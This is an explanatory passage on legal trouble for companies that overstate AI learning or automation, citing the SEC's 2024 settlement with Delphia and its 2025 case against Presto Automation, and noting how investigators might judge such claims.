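Companies can also get into legal trouble for misleading claims about learning. In March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced a settlement with Delphia, an investment adviser based in Toronto. Between 2019 and 2023, Delphia had told clients and the public that it used clients' data to make its AI smarter and better at choosing investments. According to the SEC, Delphia did not have the AI capabilities it claimed. The company paid a penalty of $225,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

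In this case, the SEC did not have to measure whether the AI had improved, because data that a company doesn't use can't improve its AI, whether through retraining or retrieval. A company that stored its clients' data and called the result learning would be harder to judge. The judgment would depend partly on the company's wording and any tests it had done.

In January 2025, the SEC brought a case against Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company that had claimed its voice system removed the need for people to take drive-through orders. The SEC found that the vast majority of orders still needed human help, but it imposed no penalty, partly because of the company's cooperation and financial condition. The claim concerned automation rather than self-improvement, but an investigator could also ask how often people had to step in while an AI system was supposedly improving itself.
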